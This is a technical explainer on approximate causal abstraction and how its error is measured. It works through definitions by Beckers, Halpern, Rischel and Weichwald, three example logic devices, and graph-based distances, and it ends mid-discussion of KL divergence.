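# Approximate Causal Abstraction and How Its Error Is Measured

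## What is a causal abstraction, and why is the match rarely exact?

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose predictions match those of a more detailed model of the same system, including predictions about what would happen if someone intervened to change part of it. Many systems can be described at more than one level of detail. A political scientist can explain an election by the choices of individual voters or by the behaviour of a few large groups, and a psychologist can explain an action by firing neurons or by beliefs and desires. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from cases like these and ask when the coarser model is a faithful summary of the finer one.

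*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hardware that operates on bits of memory and the assembly code it implements. The code leaves out much of the hardware's detail but is exact about what it does describe. Most simplified models are not exact, and the first difficulty is measuring how far off they are.

### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables, such as inputs and noise, get their values from outside the model. Each of the others has an equation that determines its value from its causes. A context is one complete setting of the outside variables. If no variable causes itself, directly or through others, solving the equations in order gives every variable exactly one value in each context. If each context also has a probability, the model is probabilistic.

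A small model serves as an example throughout. It has three input bits A, B and C, an inner variable S = A AND B, and an output Y = S AND C. AND yields 1 when both arguments are 1 and 0 otherwise, so Y is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. Each input bit copies a value set outside the model, so there are eight contexts.

An intervention sets a variable to a value, overriding that variable's own equation and leaving all the others unchanged. Setting S to 1 is usually written do(S = 1). If we observe that S is 1, we can conclude that A and B are both 1. We learn nothing about A and B by setting S to 1, because they keep the values the context gave them. Y then equals C, so on the input 0 0 1 the model yields Y = 0 without the intervention and Y = 1 under do(S = 1). A model with the single equation Y = A and B and C would produce the same outputs on all eight inputs, but it would have no S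 to set, so it would not describe how the output comes about.

A causal model comes with a list of allowed interventions, because some interventions are of no interest and others make no sense. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, doubt that changing the temperature while holding the other two constant is a meaningful intervention. Any comparison between two models considers only the allowed interventions.

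### Translating between the levels

Comparing a low-level model with a high-level one requires an abstraction map, written τ, that translates each complete low-level state into a high-level state. In a circuit, τ might map a high voltage on a wire to 1 and a low voltage to 0. Every high-level state must be the translation of at least one low-level state. Beckers and Halpern point out that without this condition, a modeller could add a variable that creates high-level states with no low-level counterpart, and the model would still count as an abstraction.

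The maps that matter most in practice are constructive. A constructive map assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and determines the high-level variable's value from that group alone. The map ignores any low-level variables that belong to no group.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, who each vote for or against a proposition, and two advertisements that the campaign may run. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall count with one bit recording which side won.

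Interventions also need a translation, which is given by the intervention map, written ω. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ by applying τ to every low-level state compatible with a given low-level intervention. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise, ω is undefined for that low-level intervention. For example, fixing all 33 votes in the first group, 20 in favour and 13 against, translates into setting the group's total to 20. Forcing one voter in that group to vote in favour has no translation, because the total could still be anything from 1 to 33 and no high-level intervention sets a total to a range. The list of allowed interventions has to leave such cases out.

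If the modeller could choose ω freely, far too much would count as an abstraction. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in another. A freely chosen ω, unlike one fixed by τ, can translate "set X₁ to 1" in the first model into "set both to 1" in the second. If the models allow only these kinds of intervention, each counts as an abstraction of the other, even though they disagree about whether X₁ affects X₂.

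### The exact condition

The two maps give two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level result. The first is to carry out the intervention in the low-level model and translate the resulting state into the high-level model. The second is to translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the high-level model. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, reviews the proposed definitions of abstraction and finds the same intuition behind all of them, that both ways should give the same result.

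Write L(u, i) for the state of the low-level model in context u under intervention i, and H for the high-level model in the same way. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the low-level model if

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every low-level context u and every allowed intervention i. The extra map τ_U translates low-level contexts into high-level ones. It can drop details, such as a source of noise that the high-level model does not contain, but every high-level context must come from at least one low-level context. Doing nothing normally counts as an allowed intervention as well, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour along with the results of interfering.

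The condition can fail for a falling object described at the low level by its velocity, height and mass, and at the high level by its kinetic and potential energy. If an intervention sets only the mass to some positive value, velocity and height could still be anything, so every combination of energies remains possible and ω translates the intervention into doing nothing. But changing the mass of a moving object does change its energies, so the low-level and high-level results differ. Beckers and Halpern restore the match by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables together. Whether a model is an exact abstraction therefore depends on the allowed interventions as well as the system.

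### Three devices

Suppose an engineer wants to build the small model with inputs A, B and C, and ends up with three different devices. Each has three input wires a, b and c, one inner wire m and one output wire y, and each wire is either low or high. The same constructive map applies to all three devices. It maps low to 0 and high to 1, and takes A, B and C from the input wires, S from m and Y from y. Setting m high therefore translates to do(S = 1). Any setting of any of the wires is allowed.

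- **The noisy device** has the intended wiring, m = a and b, y = m and c, except that its output flips with probability 0.02, whatever the inputs are.
- **The always-zero device** has the intended inner wire, but its last gate is stuck, so that the output is 0 on every input.
- **The regrouped device** has no fault in its parts. It combines the inputs in another order: m = b and c, then y = a and m.

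The table sets the devices beside the model when nobody intervenes.

| A B C | Model: S | Model: Y | Noisy device: chance of output 1 | Always-zero device: output | Regrouped device: inner wire | Regrouped device: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
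| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model is not an exact abstraction of any of them, though the reasons differ a good deal.

For the noisy device, a low-level context consists of the three inputs and a noise bit that decides whether the output flips. Whenever the noise bit is 1, the two routes give different values of Y. The exact condition must hold in every context, however improbable, so even a device that erred once in a billion runs would fail it. Adding a noise bit to the high-level model would make the match exact again, but the model would then describe a gate that errs one time in fifty instead of the function "A and B and C".

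The always-zero device gives the right output on seven of the eight inputs, but only because the right output for those seven is 0. An intervention can expose the fault on these inputs too. On the input 0 0 1, for example, the device is correct without an intervention, but if we set its inner wire high, the model gives Y = 1 while the device still gives 0.

Testing outputs alone cannot distinguish the regrouped device from the model, but the device's inner wire does not match S. On the input 0 1 1, the inner wire is high although S should be 0. On the input 1 0 0, setting the inner wire high makes the device output 1, whereas do(S = 1) in the model leaves Y at 0 because C is 0. Having τ ignore the inner wire and compute S from the wires a and b would not fix the mismatch. S would then share its low-level variables with A and B, so the map would not be constructive. Also, no state of the device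 would translate into a state with A = 0 and S = 1, which the model can reach by intervention. The regrouped device instead exactly fits a different high-level model, one with an inner variable "B and C".

### Why exactness fails in practice

Real systems rarely match their simplified models exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, describes a gas whose particles take up no room and collide without friction or attraction, which is not how actual molecules behave. Beckers and colleagues see the law as an approximation followed by an abstraction. The approximation replaces real collisions with frictionless, elastic ones, and the abstraction replaces the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature.

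Even for idealised particles, a difficulty would remain because one high-level intervention corresponds to many low-level ones. Someone could in principle set a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the average was 70 °F. A single temperature variable has the same value for this room and an evenly heated one, although temperatures within the two rooms differ greatly. Physicists deal with this by restricting the law to gases in equilibrium, which in effect limits the contexts and interventions to those where the law is nearly right.

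*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) derives the high-level variables of a climate model from data. The researchers used 13,140 maps of east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific and as many of sea surface temperature, each a 9-by-55 grid of weekly averages from 1979 to 2014. Their method puts two wind maps in the same state if sea temperatures have the same probabilities under both, and two temperature maps in the same state if they are equally probable under every wind. They looked for four wind states and four temperature states. Without any information about past El Niño events, the method produced a temperature state that looks very much like El Niño, a recurring warming of the eastern Pacific. About three quarters of the maps in that state exceed the conventional threshold of half a degree above normal. In the model,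 the state occurs only with unusually westerly winds at the equator. Under those winds it has a probability of about 1/4, and the rest of the time there is a milder warming off the American coast.

This simplification is only approximate. It would be exact if each temperature map had the same probability under every wind map in a given state. Chalupka and colleagues call meeting this condition strictly a "measure-zero event", meaning that perfect ties make up a vanishing share of all the ways the probabilities could have come out. They conclude that any science that uses large-scale variables must assume the condition holds at least approximately.

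Their procedure adds further approximations. It compares only the average temperature map for each wind map, because whole distributions are very hard to estimate from a dataset of this size, but two distributions with the same average can still differ. The data are also purely observational, and sea temperatures in turn affect the wind, so the researchers are cautious about interpreting the model causally at all.

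In one check, they shuffled the weeks to break any link between winds and temperatures, then ran the method again. The four wind states now had nearly the same probabilities attached to them and so amounted to a single state, as they should. On the temperature side, two of the four states had probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.27 under every wind. They note that whether these count as one state or two depends on whether 0.25 is close enough to 0.27. The exact definition doesn't settle this, because it distinguishes only between equal and unequal probabilities and sets no tolerance for small differences.

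*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes all inferences as inherently approximate when people learn abstractions from finite data. Beckers and colleagues argue more broadly that high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. Assembly code is an exception if the bottom level is the bits in memory. It seems much less clearly an exception if the bottom level is the voltages, which drift and occasionally land on the wrong side of a threshold.

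If exact matches are this rare, a definition that covers only exact matches is of limited use. Geiger and colleagues call exact abstraction an "all-or-nothing" notion. Of the three devices, the one that errs in 2 runs out of 100 fails the test, just as the one that ignores its inputs does. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which introduced an early form of the exact condition, acknowledges that no model is "correct" and leaves the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to later work.

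Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between a system and its simplified model by the worst disagreement over all allowed interventions, but many other measures have been proposed. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty candidate measures on ten systems, including a simulated gas paired with the ideal gas law, and reports that researchers have reached no consensus. Someone must also decide how much error to tolerate. The noisy device still seems to compute "A and B and C" at a flip rate of 0.02, but at 0.5 its output is random, so the cutoff has to fall somewhere between the two. The always-zero device raises a different problem, because it can be described as computing "A and B and C" badly or the constant 0 perfectly.

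## How far is a simplified causal model from the system it describes?

All three devices fail the exact condition, but the condition doesn't measure how badly each one fails. Beckers and colleagues measure this using the same two routes that the exact condition compares. For a given context and low-level intervention, they follow both routes to the high level and measure the distance between the two resulting states. Scoring a whole model requires choosing how to measure the distance between two states and how to combine many such distances into a single score.

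### A distance between states

A state assigns a value to every variable in a model. The measure starts from a metric on high-level states, a function d that gives each pair of states a non-negative distance. This distance is 0 exactly when the two states are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the total distance through a third state.

Beckers and colleagues prescribe no particular metric. They imagine a model with five variables, of which the third is a person's gender and the fourth a person's height, and a distance of the form

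√(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + w₅(x₅ − x₅′)²)

where the weights w express how much a researcher cares about each variable. A researcher with no interest in gender can set w₃ to 0, and wrong predictions about gender then cost her nothing. A colleague with the same data may care about gender and ignore height. No single metric suits both of them, so the authors leave the choice to whoever uses the model, while warning that it makes a crucial difference to the result.

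Strictly speaking, a weight of 0 violates the definition of a metric, because two states that differ only in gender then have distance 0 without being identical. This matters little as long as readers understand a perfect score to mean agreement on the remaining variables only.

Choosing a distance is harder when the values are categories. For the four sea-temperature states of the El Niño model, the distance between any two different states could simply be 1. It could also be the difference between their average temperatures, so that mistaking a mild warming for El Niño counts as a smaller error than mistaking a cold spell for it. Both are metrics, but the choice between them can change which of two candidate models has the smaller error.

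The variables in the three devices are all bits, and the scores below use the number of variables on which two states differ as the distance between them. If the model predicts A = B = C = S = Y = 1 and the device ends up with the same values except Y = 0, the distance is 1.

### The worst case

The simplest comparison is between two models that have the same variables, contexts and allowed interventions and differ only in their equations. For each context u and intervention i, both models yield a state, and d gives the distance between the two states. The distance between the models is the largest of these:

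d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over i and u of d(M₁(u, i), M₂(u, i))

If d_max is at most α, then M₁ is an α-approximation of M₂. Because d_max is a maximum, this guarantees that the two models' predictions lie within α of each other for every intervention and context. But it also means that the single worst combination of context and intervention determines the score, however well the models agree everywhere else.

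A low-level and a high-level model have different variables, so their states have no direct distance. The measure d_τ first brings everything up to the high level:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i and u of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))) ]

The expression in brackets is the distance between the results of the two routes, which the exact condition requires to be equal. The maximum is over all allowed low-level interventions and all low-level contexts. If d_τ is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α, in the metric's units.

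The minimum in front is there because nothing has yet fixed the map τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts. Beckers and colleagues think this map plays no major role and simply take the best one available. Suppose two models each have one variable X and one outside bit u, with X = u in one and X = 1 − u in the other. They differ only in what they call the two contexts. A map that swaps 0 and 1 makes them agree completely, so d_τ is 0, although d_max, which compares each context with itself, is 1. (Beckers and colleagues state that the two measures coincide when both models have the same variables and τ changes nothing. As the example shows, this also requires that τ_U change nothing.)

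The minimum is outside the maximum, so one context map must work for every intervention. The map must also reach every high-level context. Without that requirement, the always-zero device could have an error of 0 if no interventions were allowed and the metric compared only outputs. The map would send all eight low-level contexts to the high-level context in which all inputs are 0, where the model also outputs 0. With the requirement, some low-level context must map to the high-level context with three 1s, where the model outputs 1 and the device outputs 0, so the error is 1.

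An error of 0 is equivalent to exact abstraction. If the largest distance is 0, then all the distances are 0, and a metric assigns 0 only to identical states. The two routes therefore end in the same state for every context and every intervention, which is the condition for exact abstraction, and the context map that achieves the minimum is the τ_U in that condition. The same argument works in reverse, so exact abstraction is a special case of approximate abstraction.

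### Averaging over contexts

The worst case takes no account of probability. The noisy device has a context with a flipped output for every input, so its worst-case error is 1, however rare the flips. When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over contexts with an average:

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of [ max over i of Σ_u P(u) · d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i))) ]

The sum is the expected distance between the two routes under intervention i. The score is still the maximum over interventions, so it is the expected error under the worst intervention. The context map must now also preserve probabilities, so the low-level contexts it sends to a given high-level context must have a total probability equal to that context's probability in the high-level model.

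Many small errors can have the same average as a few large ones. A model that is always wrong by 0.1 °C has an expected error of 0.1 °C, and so does a model that is right in 99 contexts out of 100 and wrong by 10 °C in the last. Someone mainly concerned about large errors can use another version, d_β, which fixes a threshold β, computes for each intervention the probability that the distance is at least β, and takes the largest of these probabilities. With β set to 1 °C, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.01. This version ignores errors smaller than β and counts an error of 20 °C the same as one of 2 °C.

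For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues call an abstraction exact if both routes lead to the same probability distribution over high-level states under every allowed intervention. They measure error, however, by comparing states context by context, and the two comparisons can give different results.

Suppose the only outside influence is a fair coin. In one model, Y equals the result of the coin whatever X is. In the other, Y equals the coin if X is 0 and the opposite of the coin if X is 1. In both models, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability after either do(X = 0) or do(X = 1), so each model is an exact abstraction of the other under the definition based on distributions. But a context map has to pair up the coin's results in the same way for every intervention. If it pairs heads with heads, the models disagree on every toss under do(X = 1), and if it pairs heads with tails, they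 disagree on every toss under do(X = 0), so the error is 1. Beckers and colleagues state that an error of 0 is again equivalent to exact abstraction, but this example shows that, with these definitions, equal distributions don't guarantee an error of 0, although an error of 0 does guarantee equal distributions.

The right comparison depends on whether it matters what would have happened on the same toss. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) interpret the measure as a 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. On that reading, the pairing may change from one intervention to the next, and the two coin models are at distance 0.

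In practice, comparing distributions may be the only option. The simulated gas that Méloux and colleagues use as a test system, for example, draws fresh random numbers in every run, and nothing matches a particular draw at the low level with one at the high level. Comparing individual runs would be misleading even if the high-level model were perfect. Two copies of the noisy device with separate sources of noise have identical output probabilities for every input, but their outputs differ in 3.92% of runs because exactly one of the two flips that often.

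### Many ways to carry out one intervention

Taking the maximum over low-level interventions also creates a problem, because the error then depends on whichever intervention is worst for the high-level model. If the high-level intervention sets a room to 70 °F, the worst case could be superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues object that the purpose of an abstraction is often to ignore such rare cases. They add that people frequently know only which high-level intervention they are making, because they can't observe how it is carried out at the low level.

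One may still know something about the mechanism. A heater with a fan circulates the air and will most likely warm the room fairly evenly. An intervention distribution records this kind of knowledge. For each high-level intervention j, it gives the probability P(i | j) that someone who carries out j does so by way of the low-level intervention i. The error for j is then an average over both sources of uncertainty:

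Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i | j) · d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), j))

The score is the largest of these averages over all high-level interventions j, for the best context map.

Suppose the high-level model predicts the temperature at a desk once someone has set the room to 70 °F. In 99 cases out of 100 the fan works and the prediction is off by 0.5 °F. In the other case the fan is broken and the prediction is off by 20 °F. Taking the maximum over low-level interventions gives an error of 20 °F, while averaging over the intervention distribution gives 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.7 °F. The definition requires a positive probability for every allowed low-level intervention that translates into j, so unusual ways of heating the room keep some weight unless the modeller excludes them from the allowed interventions.

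Rischel and Weichwald adopt the idea for their own measure. They express it as a kernel, which here assigns each high-level intervention a probability distribution over low-level ones. Their example is a model that replaces two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, with total cholesterol. If people change their total cholesterol only through a few diets that affect LDL and HDL in comparable ways, the simplified model's error is small. If any diet is possible, the same total can have very different effects, and the error increases. They argue that removing unwanted interventions from the allowed list can't express this, because a list can't show that some of the remaining interventions are more probable than others.

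Two more recent definitions average over interventions instead of taking a maximum. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* averages the error over both interventions and environments (distributions of the outside influences). *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) places a probability distribution on the low-level interventions and uses the resulting average error to judge a high-level model learned by an algorithm. Under regularity conditions on the learned equations, it proves a bound on this error that shrinks in proportion to the quantity the algorithm minimises in training. An average is easier to estimate from samples than a maximum, but a small average doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular intervention. Even when the average is 0, the error can be nonzero for interventions to which the distribution gives no probability.

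### Scoring the three devices

An intervention can leave each of the five wires alone, set it low or set it high, which makes 3⁵ = 243 interventions, counting the one that does nothing. There are eight input patterns, which we assume are equally probable, and the noisy device also has a noise bit. The cases are few enough to enumerate. Each high-level intervention corresponds to exactly one low-level intervention, so using an intervention distribution would make no difference. The best context map always copies the three inputs and drops the noise bit.

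The noisy device has a worst-case error of 1 and an expected error of 0.02. When the noise bit is 1, the output is wrong whether or not someone intervenes, unless the intervention sets the output wire itself. Everything else matches the model. No other context map can lower the expected error, because with no intervention, a state with a flipped output differs from every state the model can be in.

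Without interventions, the always-zero device has an expected error of 1/8, since its output differs from the model's only on the input 1 1 1. Intervening to set one input wire high raises the expected error to 1/4, because the other two are both high a quarter of the time. Setting two high raises it to 1/2. With all three set high, the model always outputs 1 and the device always outputs 0, so the expected error is 1. This is the maximum over interventions, and it doesn't depend on the input probabilities because the intervention fixes all three inputs.

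The regrouped device's score depends on whether the high-level model includes S. If the model includes S and there is no intervention, the inner wire disagrees with S on the inputs 0 1 1 and 1 1 0, so the expected error is 1/4. That is twice the always-zero device's score under the same conditions, although the regrouped device's output is never wrong. If interventions on the inputs are also allowed, setting them to 1 1 0 produces a mismatch in every context, and the expected error rises to 1.

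If we leave S out of the high-level model, its only equation is Y = A and B and C. If we also allow interventions only on the input and output wires, the regrouped device scores 0 on every version of the measure, so the model is again an exact abstraction of it.

The restriction on interventions is necessary here. If τ ignores the inner wire but setting it is still allowed, ω translates "set the inner wire high" into doing nothing, so the high-level model predicts no effect. But with a high, b low and the inner wire high, the device outputs 1 where the model has Y = 0, and the expected error is 1. A faultless device with the intended wiring would also score 1 under these rules, for example with its inner wire and c set high and a set low. The high score therefore reflects a mismatch between the model's variables and the allowed interventions rather than a fault in the device. Keeping S in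 the model and giving it weight 0 in the metric wouldn't help the regrouped device either, because setting S still leads to wrong predictions about Y.

For these devices, the probability of an error of at least β equals the expected error for any β above 0 and up to 1, because the number of wrong variables in every context is either 0 or 1.

### Why not compare the graphs?

A more common way to compare two causal models is to draw each as a graph, with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects, and count the differences. The structural Hamming distance is the number of pairs of variables whose arrow is missing from one graph or reversed between the two. The noisy device scores 0 because it has the same arrows as the model, if we leave its source of noise out of the graph. The always-zero device scores 2 because it lacks the two arrows into Y. The regrouped device scores 4 because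 it lacks two of the model's arrows and has two extra ones.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, argue that this count ignores the purpose of causal graphs, which is to predict the effects of interventions. In their example, X₁ causes X₂, and both cause three further variables, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One estimated graph adds an arrow from Y₁ to Y₂, and another reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂, so each differs from the true graph by one arrow. The extra arrow does not harm predictions, because with enough data it becomes clear that Y₁ makes no further difference to Y₂. The reversed arrow leads to wrong estimates of X₂'s effects, because finding the effect of X₂ on Y₁ requires correcting for their common cause X₁, and the reversed graph gives no reason to do so.

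Their structural intervention distance counts the ordered pairs of variables (i, j) for which the estimated graph can lead to wrong probabilities for j after an intervention on i. The graph with the superfluous arrow has a distance of 0 and the graph with the reversed arrow has a distance of 8, out of 20 possible pairs. To check the count numerically, they generated 20,000 pairs of random graphs, each with a randomly chosen linear model. In every case, the distance equalled the number of causal effects that were wrong when computed from the second graph.

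How good a method looks can depend on which of the two counts is used. Peters and Bühlmann tested the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causal graphs from data, on systems with five variables and 100 data points. The algorithm often leaves the direction of some arrows open, so its output allows several graphs. A randomly drawn graph beat the worst of these in 77 of 100 experiments when scored by structural intervention distance, but random graphs beat the algorithm in only 8 when scored by structural Hamming distance.

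Beckers and colleagues also judge models by their predictions about interventions, but unlike the structural intervention distance, their measure allows interventions on several variables at once, records how far apart the predictions are, and applies to models with different variables. For comparison, they restate the structural intervention distance for models with equations as the number of pairs (X, Y) for which some setting of X leads to different probabilities for Y in the two models. This count gives a rather strange ranking of the three devices.

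For the noisy device, the model is wrong about four of the 20 pairs, the effects of A, B, C and S on Y. Under do(A = 1), for example, the model gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.25, while the device outputs 1 with probability 0.26. The model is wrong about the same four pairs for the always-zero device, which outputs 1 with probability 0, so the number of wrong pairs is the same for a slight error and a total failure.

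The regrouped device does best, with only two wrong pairs, the effects of A and of C on the inner variable. The count does not reflect that S affects the output differently in the model and the device. With S set to 1, the model's output equals C and the device's output equals its input a. C and a each equal 1 with probability 1/2, so the output probabilities match. Setting S and A to 1 and C to 0 reveals the difference, but requires intervening on three variables at once.

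The table collects the scores. The model includes S except in the last row.

| Measure | Noisy device | Always-zero device | Regrouped device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Hamming distance | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairs with a wrong effect, out of 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst-case error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected error, no interventions | 0.02 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Expected error, any wire may be set | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
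| Expected error, S left out and the inner wire off limits | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

### Does the metric assume what it should test?

Rischel and Weichwald grant that a metric on states has the advantage of being adjustable to capture whatever aspects of a system are of interest, but they see two problems with it. The metric compares high-level states, so the modeller has to choose the high-level variables before measuring anything, even though those variables are what is being tested. She must also decide how important these newly invented variables are before she can assess the abstraction, which they find unnatural when the aim is to search for good abstractions or compare several.

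The score depends on which variables the model includes. Leaving out S, which also rules out setting the inner wire, takes the regrouped device from the worst possible score to a perfect one. If every device had a second output wire that copied the first, and the model had a matching variable, each flip of the noisy device would produce two wrong values and its expected error would double to 0.04. Dividing by the number of variables would prevent this, but then a modeller could lower the score by adding variables that are always right. A score of 0.02 for one set of variables and 0.04 for another therefore doesn't show that the first abstraction is better.

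They also object that choosing a metric takes detailed knowledge of the system and of what the model is for. Anyone with that knowledge, they argue, can skip the metric and judge the model by the actions it recommends, while others need a measure of general resemblance that serves many purposes. They propose a measure from information theory, based on how well a single sample reveals which of two distributions it came from, that needs no metric on the states.

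Beckers and colleagues could reply that relevance depends on the application, and that a measure should let the user specify what is relevant. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, give this some support. They argue that the procedure behind the El Niño model, which groups states by their probabilities alone, merges states that a decision-maker has reason to keep apart and separates states that she has reason to merge. Rischel and Weichwald cite the same work for the opposite conclusion, that when the task is known, one should evaluate decisions directly.

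Doing without a metric is also not fully neutral, because it can treat small and large errors alike. Suppose a model predicts a temperature of exactly 70 °F. Whether the true value is certain to be 71 °F or certain to be 100 °F, a single sample reveals with certainty whether it came from the predicted distribution or the true one. A measure based only on how easily the distributions can be told apart therefore gives both errors the maximum score. That may be right for labels with no order, but for temperatures it discards the size of the error, which almost every user would want to keep.

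The objection is therefore strongest when someone compares the scores of abstractions with different variables as if they were on a common scale. It is much weaker when the variables are fixed for reasons outside the measure. An engineer who will only ever read the output wire has a reason to leave S out, and for her the regrouped device is perfect. A colleague who plans to connect another circuit to the inner wire has to keep S, and for him the device is wrong on two of the eight inputs even without an intervention.

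## Do errors add up when simplifications are combined?

The scores so far compare one detailed model with one simplified model, but people often simplify in several steps. For example, an engineer may reduce a circuit from voltages to bits, and a colleague may later drop the noise. If each has measured the error of their own step, they would like to know the error of the final model without comparing it directly with the original circuit.

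### Approximating before or after abstracting

Beckers and colleagues study combinations of approximations, which change a model's equations but keep its variables, and exact abstractions, which change the variables without adding error. The order of these steps affects how easily one can predict the final error.

Suppose H is an exact abstraction of the system L, and H′ approximates H to within α. For every context and allowed intervention, H predicts exactly the translated state of L, and H′ predicts a state within α of it. H′ is therefore an approximate abstraction of L with an error of at most α. In the noisy device example, a high-level model with its own noise bit matches the device exactly. A model that has the noise bit but doesn't use it differs from that exact model by an expected error of 0.02, so it differs from the device by at most 0.02 as well, which agrees with the device's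 score in the previous section.

Now reverse the order. L′ approximates the system L to within α, and H is an exact abstraction of L′. Here α is a distance between low-level states, in volts perhaps, whereas the final error is a distance between high-level states. The two metrics need have nothing to do with each other. Beckers and colleagues show that the final error is at most kα, where

k = max over i and u of d_H(τ(L(u, i)), τ(L′(u, i))) / d_L(L(u, i), L′(u, i))

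The denominator is the low-level distance between what the system does and what its approximation predicts. The numerator is the distance between the same two states after translation, so k is the largest factor by which τ stretches these distances. (The maximum has to skip cases where the two low-level states are identical, since the ratio would be 0/0.)

A threshold can make k very large. Suppose τ maps an output voltage of 0.5 volts or more to 1 and anything lower to 0. If the device outputs 0.49 volts and the approximation gives 0.51, the low-level distance is 0.02 volts and the high-level distance is 1, a ratio of 50. Averaging keeps k small. The average of a hundred temperatures can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them, so if d_L is that largest change, k is at most 1.

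The bound kα can also be far too high, because the greatest stretch and the greatest low-level distance may occur in different cases. If the approximation is off by 0.3 volts elsewhere, well away from the threshold, then α is 0.3 and kα is 15, although a single bit can't be wrong by more than 1. Calculating k requires all the translated distances anyway, and the largest of them is a tighter bound than kα.

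### Approximate abstractions that can't be split

It would also be useful to split a given approximate abstraction into an exact abstraction and an approximation. If this can be done with the exact abstraction first, the high-level model has workable variables and only its equations are wrong, so better equations would remove the error completely.

Beckers and colleagues give an example in which no such split exists. Three low-level bits form a chain in which X₁ copies an outside bit, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The high-level variable Y₁ is the pair (X₁, X₃), and Y₂ is X₂. This map is constructive. The allowed interventions set X₁ and X₃ together or leave both alone. In the high-level model, both members of Y₁ equal the outside bit, and Y₂ copies the first member of Y₁.

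When the outside bit is 0, setting X₂ to 0 leaves the pair at (0, 0), and setting it to 1 turns the pair into (0, 1), because X₃ copies X₂. A correct high-level model would therefore need Y₂ to affect Y₁. Setting the pair to (0, 1) makes X₂ equal 0, and setting it to (1, 0) makes X₂ equal 1, so Y₁ would also have to affect Y₂. These models don't permit two variables to cause each other. The given high-level model leaves out the effect of Y₂ on Y₁, and its error is 1 if we count wrong variables. No change of equations can bring the error down to 0, because Y₁ combines the two ends of a causal chain.

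One can at least check for such cases. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable intermediate model exists, at either level, is solvable in nondeterministic polynomial time. This means that one can verify a guessed answer in a number of steps polynomial in the product of the number of allowed interventions and the number of low-level contexts. Finding the answer may still take a long search. For the noisy device, the product is 243 × 16 = 3,888, and each additional wire that one may set triples the number of interventions.

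They also state that, for constructive maps, one can always find in polynomial time a low-level model of which H is an exact abstraction. This model has the same variables, contexts and interventions as the real system, but its equations may differ. The proof works backwards from H, taking the state H predicts for each context and intervention and picking a low-level state that translates into it.

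As stated, this result is too general. Suppose the bits A and B form one group, τ outputs whether they differ, and under H they never do. If an intervention can set either bit alone, the other must take the same value, so again each would have to cause the other. The construction works if every intervention sets all the variables in a group or none of them. The three devices meet this condition because each wire is its own group.

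Even then, the theorem does not limit the distance between the low-level model it finds and the real system. The proof allows any map between contexts that reaches every high-level context, and it does not use α. For the always-zero device, the construction could produce a device with the intended wiring, but it could equally produce one that also inverts every outside bit it reads. It would also produce a perfectly matching device for a high-level model in which Y is always 1. The existence of such a split is therefore no evidence that H is close to the original system.

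### When small steps lead far away

Most simplifications both change the variables and introduce some error, so Rischel and Weichwald consider approximate abstractions applied in sequence, such as simplifying a model M to M′ and then M′ to M″. Ideally, the total error would be at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. Whether this holds depends on how one measures error.

A common way to compare a predicted distribution q with a reference distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

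KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

It is 0 if the distributions are equal. It becomes large if q gives very little probability to something that happens often under p.

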